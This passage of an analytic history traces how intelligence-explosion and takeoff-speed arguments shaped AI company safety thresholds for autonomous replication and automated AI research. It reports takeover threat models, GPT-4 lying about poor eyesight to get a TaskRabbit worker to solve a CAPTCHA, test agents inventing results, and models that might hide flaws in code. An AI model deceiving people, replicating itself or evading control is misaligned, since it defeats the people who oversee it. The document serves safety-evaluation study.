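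In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, while people who expected a fast takeoff did not. The argument from slightly worse versions is more persuasive about technology than about the economy, because a company could use its slightly worse AI for its own research long before most businesses worked out how to use it. The state of AI research would then give an earlier warning than economic output.

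Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made automated research the milestone to watch. In his 2021 essay series *The Most Important Century*, he introduced the term PASTA, for a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI would not need to be a single system, resemble a human mind or do every job. If it could do research, the feedback loop in the economists' models could start, with new ideas leading to more AI researchers, who would produce more new ideas.

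Karnofsky defined the critical machine by one kind of work, whereas Good had required it to surpass people at everything. Karnofsky's definition is much closer to how companies now write their thresholds, but PASTA covers all of science and technology, including work in physical laboratories. A company's threshold concerns only AI research, which AI could automate earlier because most of it happens on computers. The resemblance does not show that any company took its threshold from these essays.

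### From a fifth of all tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, combined the gradual approach and the feedback loop in one model. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, described the model as Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with quantitative predictions. Davidson credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanked Karnofsky, Christiano and Yudkowsky for comments. These credits are much stronger evidence of links between the writers than similar arguments would be. Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can try their own assumptions.

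Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to automate the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. At 20 percent, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson admits that this threshold is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 percent, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

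The calculation is like working out how long a journey takes from its distance and speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. One estimate started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which would mean a factor of 90,000. Another estimate started from human brains, where a 10 percent increase in size goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this, "heroically" by his own account, to a brain ten times as large, and got a factor of about 100.

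The speed depends on the product of three things: software quality, computation per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. Davidson expected investors to "wake up" once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would roughly triple each year until it reached a practical limit. Total spending on chips would double about every three years. To predict how research spending improves chips and software, Davidson fitted growth equations to past data. Each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings of computation per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In the notation above, r for software is therefore 1.25.

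As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks in chip design, software research and the wider economy. That brings in more money and better technology, which make the next training runs even larger. With Davidson's best guesses, the full model takes about five years to get from 20 to 100 percent, compared with about 12 years without this feedback.

Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Half of the runs that reached full automation by 2100 took less than three years to get there from 20 percent automation. For his own estimate, he adjusted the results for things the model leaves out.

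| Years from 20 to 100 percent | Model, all cognitive tasks | Model, chip and software research tasks | Davidson's own estimate, all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance of taking less than | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Even chance of taking less than | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 90 percent chance of taking less than | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Research takes longer to automate than the economy as a whole only because it starts earlier. Davidson thought AI research might be much easier to automate than most other work, so AI might be doing most of that research by the time it could do a fifth of the tasks in the economy. The remaining automation would then go quickly. In the middle of the range, software's doubling time is 2.4 years five years before full automation, 1.2 years two years before, and about ten weeks one year before.

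In a reply to Christiano, Davidson agreed that takeoff would probably be continuous but pointed out that it could still be very fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Davidson focused on the time before AI could do everything, but he also thought AI would probably go from matching human professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. By then, AI would have increased the labour available for software research more than tenfold. Because his estimate of r was above 1, he thought it more likely than not that software alone could keep progress accelerating until total AI output had grown by several factors of ten.

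### Which assumptions matter most

Davidson also changed one input at a time to see which affected the speed of takeoff most. The training compute needed for AI that can do everything had the largest effect, followed by the distance between 20 and 100 percent. Next came how well researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. Then came how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how badly the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far a weaker model can compensate by thinking for longer.

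Although r determines whether there is an explosion at all, it is not at the top, probably because the period Davidson measures ends at full automation. Until then, companies can make fast progress simply by buying more chips and using more of them for a single training run. The returns to software research matter most afterwards, when AI does the research and new chips take time to arrive.

If the requirements for AI that can do everything stay the same, a longer distance makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI systems become useful earlier and have longer to help with research. A company that sees its models speeding up research early might therefore have a more gradual transition than it had expected, but reach full automation sooner.

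### Bottleneck tasks

Aghion and colleagues had shown that a few tasks only people can do might hold back everything else. Davidson agreed. The size of the effect depends on how easily extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which raises total research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI also does its own tasks in enormous quantities, this makes up for some of the scarcity of human work. Under Davidson's best guess about how far it does so, research can increase by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³.

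| Share of research tasks that AI does | Increase if extra AI work cannot make up for scarce human work | Largest increase under Davidson's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75 percent | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The middle column makes the same strict assumption as Thorstad's bottleneck example. Real research is probably less strict. If experiments become very easy to run, a team can try many mediocre ideas and depend less on having a few brilliant ones. But however easy coding becomes, a company still has to judge which results to trust. Davidson based the exponent of 3 on evidence he called only weakly relevant, and the table shows how much the results depend on it. The figures also measure the amount of research work done, not the speed of progress, which rises less if researchers hinder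 one another.

A lack of equipment can also hold research back. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no additional machines would make progress in chips about 100 times faster but raise world output only about sixfold. He accepted that limited computing power for experiments could slow software research.

### Guessed inputs

One reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, found Davidson's work close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity. The reviewer's most serious complaint was that Davidson had estimated the distance between 20 and 100 percent partly from how AI improves within a single field, such as the board game Go. AI can beat every human at Go and still be useless at other jobs, so progress within one field is weak evidence of the distance between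 the easiest job and the hardest. The reviewer also noted that several of the clues give only a minimum. If a journey is known to be at least 2 miles and also at least 5, the estimate should be 5 or more, not the average of the two. This criticism seems right, and it suggests a longer distance and a slower takeoff.

The same reviewer nevertheless expected takeoff to come sooner and go faster than Davidson did. A new method, such as getting a language model to reason step by step, might bring a sudden improvement that Davidson's model cannot represent. Davidson also treated better software as multiplying the value of computing power by a fixed amount. But when the reviewer compared an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend continued to the size at which Davidson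 expected AI to do everything, the improvement would be about 150 times larger than the fixed multiple implies.

Another objection was that a true singularity is impossible if every improvement takes at least some fixed time, such as a month, to put to use. Growth can head towards infinity only if the delay between inventing a better system and using it shrinks to nothing. Davidson did not model such delays, but he expected them to be short in AI research, where a company needs no approval from regulators or customers to use its own systems. That reply is reasonable for new research tools but less convincing for new models, which can take months to train. Davidson listed long training runs among the things that might slow progress after full automation.

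The reviewer also wanted tests of the model, such as starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade. One of its inputs now looks far too cautious. Davidson assumed that software efficiency for training advanced AI would double every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields had shown doubling times of one to two years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, put the figure for language models at about six months. Davidson had said that a faster pace would make takeoff faster and bring full automation forward by two to five years. The middle of his range for full automation was 2043.

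The same guess affects r. If software had been doubling every year while research effort grew as Davidson supposed, r would have been about 3 instead of 1.25. If he had underestimated the growth of research effort, r would have been lower. The estimate shows which figures somebody needs to measure, but it varies too much to show whether an explosion will happen. Other reviewers objected in the opposite direction. Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson five arguments for longer timelines, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

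Davidson's report came out in June 2023, three months before the first company safety policy, and GovAI had hosted a talk on the draft in March. People who work on AI policy therefore had a chance to hear the argument in time, though that is weak evidence that it influenced them. No company could have copied its threshold directly from the model, because a safety policy needs something that staff can test, and Davidson said it would be hard to measure what percentage of cognitive tasks an AI system can perform.

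## 2023: tests of autonomous replication lead to the first company thresholds

The first test of AI autonomy to become a threshold in a company's safety policy measured autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, gain resources and keep running without human help. The tests came from ARC Evals, a small team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The same policies also covered automated AI research, but less prominently, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave quite different reasons for worrying about it.

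### Why replication came first

Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, explained the choice in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. She argued that the harm from most technologies is limited because a person has to decide when to use them, but an AI system that seeks power can act without anyone deciding, so its harm has no such limit. Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

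Her team tried to imagine the easiest way for an AI system to take over, then tested the hardest steps. They set the danger threshold at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself if nobody tried to stop it. In practice, people would try to stop it, so a model could cross this threshold and still be easy to shut down. The test is therefore a poor forecast of disaster but a reasonable safety check, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

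The line also gave developers a simple safety argument. On its 2023 home page, ARC Evals reasoned that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if it cannot replicate, and that anyone can test by experiment whether it can. Once a model could replicate, its developer would need another argument, such as very strong security or good evidence that the model was aligned. ARC Evals was also considering voluntary standards that would in effect have set a capability threshold, since a model that could replicate would need protection from theft, close monitoring and reliable behaviour.

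In the team's main report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) broke replication into four abilities a system must have: making money, spending it on computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and changing its approach when a plan fails. The system does not have to steal its own weights, because someone else might leak or steal them.

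Self-improvement was therefore part of the definition from the start. Kinniment and colleagues warned that thousands or millions of copies, running for years, might train more advanced successors. Yudkowsky had similarly imagined an AI buying or stealing computer time to improve itself. But for ARC Evals this was only one of several things that escaped copies might do, along with blackmail and designing biological weapons. A model could also be excellent at research inside a company but unable to survive outside it, which helps explain why companies later demoted replication and gave research its own threshold.

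### What the early agents could do

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center access to early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. They tested whether it could start with a little money and an account with an AI provider, then earn more, set up copies and make itself more robust, and found that it could not. However, they were unable to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and the final version.

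The best-known episode involved TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker there to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a human tester had suggested and facilitated some of the actions, although the story spread as an example of an AI deceiving someone on its own initiative. Barnes explained that a person had acted as the model's web browser because it had no good way to use the internet. Testers also sometimes chose the best of several actions the model proposed, or corrected mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove.

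So the episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 could act alone. The help makes more sense as part of a safety test, because a model that fails even with help is further from being dangerous than one that fails without it. GPT-4 failed even with help. For example, it knew a lot about online fraud, but it would plan to send people a link to a website it had not yet built.

For the report published in August, Kinniment and colleagues let the agents work with much less help. They built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and the hardest included a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. Staff intercepted any message that might have reached the outside world. They also overrode refusals, because they were testing what the agents could do.

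The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on four of the twelve tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, and looking up facts on two websites. Agents invented results, repeated commands that had already failed, and sometimes shut down the program they were running on.

Three of the tasks that every agent failed were AI engineering tasks: installing an open-source language model on a rented server, writing the software for a new agent, and retraining a small model to handle longer texts. Kinniment and colleagues considered the last nearly as hard as replication itself. Their suite measured some of the skills involved in AI research, although it was not designed to do so.

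The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks easier than replication, so the agents' failure on most of them was good evidence that they were far from being able to replicate. The researchers were much less confident about the next generation. They warned that a model with 100 times the effective compute might be able to replicate, and that testers could miss this unless they also checked the model during training. Fine-tuning could also improve performance. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained for replication, completed four tasks, while an early version with nearly the same supporting software completed one.

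ARC Evals acknowledged in *Managing risks of our own work* that a published description of its GPT-4 experiments had inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, a popular program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself.

### AI development joins the list of dangers

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. "AI development" and "self-proliferation" were separate items, alongside hacking, deception and acquiring weapons. The paper's 21 authors included Christiano and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people at all three companies were aware of research automation as a possible danger several months before any of the companies had a safety framework.

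Shevlane and colleagues counted a model as dangerous if it could build new AI systems from scratch, including harmful ones, or adapt existing models to make them better at harmful tasks. A model also counted if, as an assistant, it greatly increased the productivity of people building AI with both peaceful and harmful uses. In each case, the problem is what somebody builds with the model's help. Shevlane and colleagues did not discuss a feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion, and they set aside "structural" risks that depend especially heavily on wider social and economic forces. Research that moves too fast for institutions to keep up would probably be one of those risks.

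They did suggest that a very capable model might need safety tests before a company used it internally as a coding assistant for AI researchers, partly because it might be able to hide subtle flaws in the code. Anthropic later gave a similar risk, sabotage inside the company, as the main threat at its lower research threshold.

Shevlane and colleagues described existing tests for self-proliferation (by ARC Evals), hacking, buying chemicals and manipulation, but named none for AI development. One practical reason replication came first is that companies could base a threshold on a test somebody had already run on their models, whereas they would have had to invent one for AI research.

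### Anthropic's first policy

By the summer of 2023, several companies had promised the White House that they would test their models for self-replication. Anthropic went further on 19 September, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into levels that require increasingly strict precautions, modeled on the biosafety levels the US government uses for dangerous germs. Anthropic's model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2.

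A model could reach level 3 either by substantially raising the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or by showing early signs of autonomous replication in the lab. Anthropic defined the second criterion much more precisely. The test would use tasks that a competent specialist could finish in roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

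Anthropic deliberately made this threshold easy to reach. It reasoned that developers could probably make a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time far more reliable without much trouble. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten at every task, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of passing any particular task. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, so the model would have to pass three, which it would do about 77 percent of the time. Even a model that succeeded on only one attempt in twenty would reach the threshold about a third of the time. The sample tasks covered ordinary programming, simple hacking and, once again, retraining an open-source language model.

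Anthropic also wanted a margin of safety. It planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering them, its successor would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next check, still below the roughly six times at which the danger would begin, so the company would have time to stop.

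The sixfold margin was more of a goal than a measurement. Such a margin is sensible if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and somebody knows how far the tests are from the danger. But nobody had measured that distance, and only a month earlier Kinniment and colleagues had written that they knew of no evidence that performance on such tasks improves continuously as models grow.

Anthropic thought a level 3 model would probably be unable to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. It worried more that somebody might steal the model and misuse it, with a small added risk that later improvements would let it spread by itself. Most of the precautions for storing such a model therefore protected against theft. If these were not ready when a model triggered the tests, Anthropic would pause training. It could also decide that the tests had been too cautious, write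 new ones and amend the policy before continuing. Because the tests were experimental, some such provision was necessary, but it let the company decide whether its own model's result counted.

"Autonomous AI research" appeared only near the end of the policy, in what Anthropic called an early guess about level 4. Under that guess, level 4 would include models whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", for example by making it much more likely that the program could soon build systems that met the other level 4 criteria. Those criteria were replicating in the real world and becoming the main source of danger in a field such as hacking.

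Anthropic was thus worried about what a thief could do with its model. It did not mention its own research speeding up, or its staff losing track of work done by AI. It also considered automated research dangerous mainly because it could lead to other dangerous systems. Amazon and Meta later took a similar view.

The policy's scope may explain this. Anthropic limited it to catastrophes that an AI model causes directly and left out broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect role. A general acceleration that gave everyone less time to react would be harder to fit into that definition than a criminal using a stolen model.

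The research item also had no test, and Anthropic did not define "massive". The company warned that its guesses about higher levels were so speculative that the final version would probably look very different. It also said that systems able to automate scientific research entirely might belong above level 4. This resembles Karnofsky's PASTA, but Anthropic cited no source for the idea.

A week after Anthropic's policy came out, ARC Evals published an outline of what such policies should contain, now online as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. ARC Evals said a developer should state which abilities would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it has, how it will test, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can check that it keeps its commitments. The two worked examples were biological weapons and autonomous replication.

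ARC Evals mentioned automated research once, in parentheses. It thought adequate protection would be extraordinarily hard if AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring that point much closer. In that case, a developer might promise to pause indefinitely until the science of AI safety had caught up. This reasoning is closer to Good's argument than Anthropic's worry about theft was, because it treats automated research as dangerous for its speed. The online text includes edits from 26 October, so the original wording may have differed.

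### OpenAI's footnote on the intelligence explosion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It covered four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI put both replication and AI research under autonomy, which it described as a prerequisite for self-improvement as well as for escape and gaining resources. A model could reach most of the levels by more than one route:

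| Level | Through replication or gaining resources | Through coding and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Reliably carries out varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as a rented server | Completes clearly specified coding tasks in small or artificial projects |
| High | No criterion | Completes new, open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working code that are a significant step towards self-improvement |
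| Critical | Survives and copies itself in the real world with little instruction, or steals its own weights | Does AI research with full autonomy |

Despite the category's name, a model could reach High only through AI research. OpenAI would then have to tighten its security, and it could not release the model until safeguards had brought the risk down to Medium. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would stop developing its capabilities until safeguards had reduced the risk to High. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, still treated research automation as a guess and attached no consequences to it.

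OpenAI gave different reasons for the High and Critical levels. At High, a model would speed up AI research immediately, but the gains might be limited or gradual, and the model would still depend on people for computing power. At Critical, fully autonomous research "could set off an intelligence explosion", which a footnote defined as a runaway cycle in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes more capable of improving itself. OpenAI added that a concentrated burst of progress could outpace its ability to anticipate and react.

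This is recognisably Good's argument, although OpenAI's machine only has to do AI research without help. Like Good, OpenAI did not try to show that the improvements would be large enough to keep the process going. In terms of the growth models, it treated r above 1 as a possibility worth guarding against. The point about a burst of progress does not depend on r being that high.

OpenAI's example of fully autonomous research was a model that finds and confirms, by itself, a way to use computing power twice as efficiently. Anthropic later adopted Epoch AI's figure of a 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, and at that rate a doubling would be worth about eight months of progress. OpenAI did not specify how long the model could take or how much it could spend, so a model that needed two years and a vast budget would match the example without speeding up progress. The example also leaves out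 a model that finds ten separate improvements of 10 percent in a month, although together they would multiply efficiency by about 2.6.

Readers at the time noticed the vagueness, and some thought the levels were too lenient. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but thought the Critical levels, and the High level for autonomy, were set too high for a risk that allows no second chance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, noted that all its tests were only illustrative. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, reviewers praised Anthropic's replication tests as impressively detailed but found that both companies had defined many thresholds too loosely to be held to them. This criticism applies especially to AI research, where the companies used phrases such as "massive boost" and "significant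 step".

Combining two abilities in one category could also hide which of them was improving. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported both kinds of test under model autonomy. GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at the replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. It solved 95 percent of coding questions from OpenAI's interviews for research jobs when it had 100 tries at each, but failed all ten attempts at a selection of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks. The model was evidently good at short problems when it had many tries, and poor at longer work of either kind.

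### The people between the theory and the policies

Christiano is connected to almost every stage of this history. He wrote *Takeoff speeds* and co-authored both the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and the August report on replication. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that he and ARC Evals were developing. METR credits him with much of that framework's intellectual content.

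ARC Evals, which wrote the first replication tests, was in direct contact with the people who had developed the theory. Karnofsky advised the group and helped with the framing and language of its outline. Davidson, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, commented on the August report. So did Carl Shulman, whose ideas Davidson had drawn on, and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute.

Some of the same people also had financial ties. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. METR announced support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme, only in October 2024, too late to affect the 2023 thresholds. ARC Evals also depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models while advising on how companies should limit themselves. This closeness still raises doubts about METR's independence.

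The evidence is strongest for the general form of the policies and for the replication tests, because Anthropic itself credited ARC Evals on both. It thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", linked to the group's August report, and wrote that it had developed its replication tests in consultation with ARC Evals and Christiano. In its announcement, Anthropic also credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach".

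ARC Evals' influence on OpenAI is less explicit. OpenAI linked to ARC Evals' outline when it recognised other organisations' work on such policies, but it did not say that it had borrowed anything. The Federation of American Scientists found the two documents similar in structure, and OpenAI used ARC Evals' terms "replication" and "adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) states that both companies developed their own versions of ARC Evals' threat model. The link and the shared terms make that very plausible for OpenAI, though a later paper's summary is weaker evidence than the companies' own words.

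There is much less evidence about where the research automation threshold came from. Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals cover the whole policy, and the company gave no source for its guess about autonomous AI research. The closest earlier match is a warning in Shevlane and colleagues' paper about models that make the builders of potentially dangerous AI more productive. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote that paper. ARC Evals had also set its replication threshold to hold even if someone stole the weights, and Anthropic made the same assumption about research. Either could have been the source, but the only evidence is similar wording and shared contacts.

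OpenAI published the argument itself, which is better evidence, but it did not say where the argument came from. The only link on that page of the framework leads to an earlier OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By 2023 AI researchers had been using Good's term for decades, so OpenAI's staff could have learned it from almost any source.

The acknowledgements show that the theorists had access to the people writing tests and policies, but not what anyone said. Davidson's comments on the August report may have had nothing to do with automated research, and neither company's policy used his percentages of automated tasks or an estimate of r. Anthropic decided to test models at frequent intervals and explained those intervals as a safety margin. Christiano's view that progress is usually gradual would also be a good reason for frequent tests, but so would a fear of sudden jumps.

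## 2024 to 2025: research automation gets a threshold of its own

Between May 2024 and April 2025, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each made automated AI research a separate category in their safety policies. They also replaced some of the vague wording of 2023 with figures, such as tripling the pace of algorithmic progress or making two years of gains in one year. Anthropic took two of the numbers behind its threshold from published measurements and guessed a third number.

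### Google DeepMind's two levels

Dragan, King and Dafoe announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The *Frontier Safety Framework* itself covers four areas: autonomy, biological weapons, hacking and machine learning R&D. For each one, Google DeepMind worked out how a model could cause severe harm and set "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds, at the minimum abilities the model would need. Machine learning R&D has two levels:

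- At level 1, a model could significantly speed up research at a leading AI company if staff used it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.
- At level 2, a model could automate all of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, "potentially enabling hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities".

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Growth is hyperbolic in the 1960 model where world population becomes infinite in 2026, in the simplest equation of Aghion and colleagues when φ is above zero, and in software progress when r is above 1. Google DeepMind's top level therefore describes the outcome that the growth models had identified, and uses its mathematical name.

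That name is more specific than OpenAI's "intelligence explosion", so whoever chose it probably knew some of the growth literature. But Google DeepMind cited none of that literature and gave no estimate of r, so the only evidence for a link is one shared technical term.

Earlier work helps explain why research became a category at all. The 2023 paper listed AI development as a dangerous capability, and its first two authors, Toby Shevlane and Seb Farquhar, both worked on Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind also linked to METR's outline and to the 2023 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and thanked METR for its expertise.

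Although it mentioned hyperbolic growth, Google DeepMind presented research automation mainly as a misuse risk. At level 1, it worried that a badly managed model could help malicious people develop cutting-edge AI, which would do more harm if AI by then had the other dangerous abilities on the list. At level 2, anyone with enough computing power might soon get past all the other thresholds. This resembles Anthropic's 2023 worry about a stolen model. Google DeepMind left the danger of AI systems acting against people for a future version of its framework.

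Google DeepMind had not yet decided which safeguards each level would need. In February 2025, it recommended particularly high security for the research levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In version 3.1 of its framework, it put machine learning R&D in a section with misalignment, separate from misuse.

### Anthropic replaces its replication threshold

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 15 October 2024. Under the 2023 version, a model that passed half of the replication tests needed stricter safeguards. The new version made replication a "checkpoint", which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead Anthropic to test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not by itself make those safeguards mandatory.

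Anthropic explained that it had adopted the replication threshold partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed models with the abilities it had first considered would not need the stricter safeguards. This supports the idea that replication came first because tests for it already existed. Anthropic also gave up its sixfold safety margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

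Anthropic justified the new research threshold mainly by arguing that rapid, unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to deal with new risks. It added that automated AI research might be an early warning that AI would soon automate research in other fields.

A model would reach the threshold if it passed either of two tests:

1. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely, judged by its performance on representative tasks.
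2. It could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute, so that the world's most capable model gained as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic would count either an observed or a projected gain.

A model could pass either test and fail the other. A company with thousands of automated junior researchers might still lack the computing power or judgement to double its pace. A very good assistant might greatly speed up senior researchers without being able to do anyone's whole job.

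Anthropic said it could rule out a model meeting either test by showing that the model had not reached the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. This is sensible for the first test, since a model that can't finish a day's programming can't replace a researcher. The inference is weaker for the second, because a model that needs frequent human help might still speed up research a great deal.

The second test also doesn't measure what caused the acceleration. If a company trained a model with about 150 times as much computation as the best one a year earlier, ordinary software progress would be enough to produce two years' worth of gains in one, even if AI did none of the research. If chips ran short, AI could greatly speed up software research and still not pass the test.

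### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The 35-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's footnote combines 4.2-fold growth in training compute, 2.8-fold gains from more efficient algorithms and 3-fold gains from improvements made after the main training run. Two years at that rate would give 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

If training compute keeps growing only 4.2-fold, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 300. Software normally contributes a factor of 8.4 (2.8 × 3), so it would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast as usual. That is close to Google DeepMind's example of a tripled pace, if "algorithmic progress" includes improvements made after training. If the term covers only more efficient training, tripling that pace would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast.

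Anthropic linked to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* for the growth in training compute. The paper estimates the compute used to train 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. It counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Fitting a single exponential growth rate to all the frontier models gives 5.3-fold growth a year, but a rate that changes around 2018 fits the data better. After that change, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9.

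This leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used huge amounts of computation to generate practice games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI recommended summarising the trend as four- to fivefold growth a year. To check this, it extended a fourfold trend from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023. The result was about half its estimate for GPT-4, a fairly small error after nearly three years of such fast growth. Epoch AI now puts growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020.

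Epoch AI also tried fitting a hyperbolic curve to the frontier models. A simple exponential curve did better every time it resampled the data.

Algorithms are harder to measure, because nobody can count efficiency directly. Anthropic linked to Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model's error on such tests, called its loss, falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text:

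loss = A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more effective every year, at a steady rate. If a new model predicts text better than an old one of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to better methods.

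On this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 per year (2^(12/8)), the figure Anthropic used. The estimate includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, because the method cannot separate them.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold growth a year. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they gave a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months, or between 64-fold and 1.5-fold growth a year.

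They also deliberately left out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic's informal 3-fold figure covers these, but the company did not explain how it got that number. The table shows the effect of changing one figure while keeping the other two the same.

| Figure changed | Growth in a normal year | Growth in two normal years | Normal years of progress in a 1,000-fold gain |
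|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 times | 1,200 times | 1.9 |
| Post-training gains of 2 instead of 3 | 24 times | 550 times | 2.2 |
| Post-training gains of 4 instead of 3 | 47 times | 2,200 times | 1.8 |
| Compute growth of 3.3 instead of 4.2 | 28 times | 770 times | 2.1 |
| Algorithmic gains of 1.5 instead of 2.8 | 19 times | 360 times | 2.4 |
| Algorithmic gains of 64 instead of 2.8 | 810 times | 650,000 times | 1.0 |

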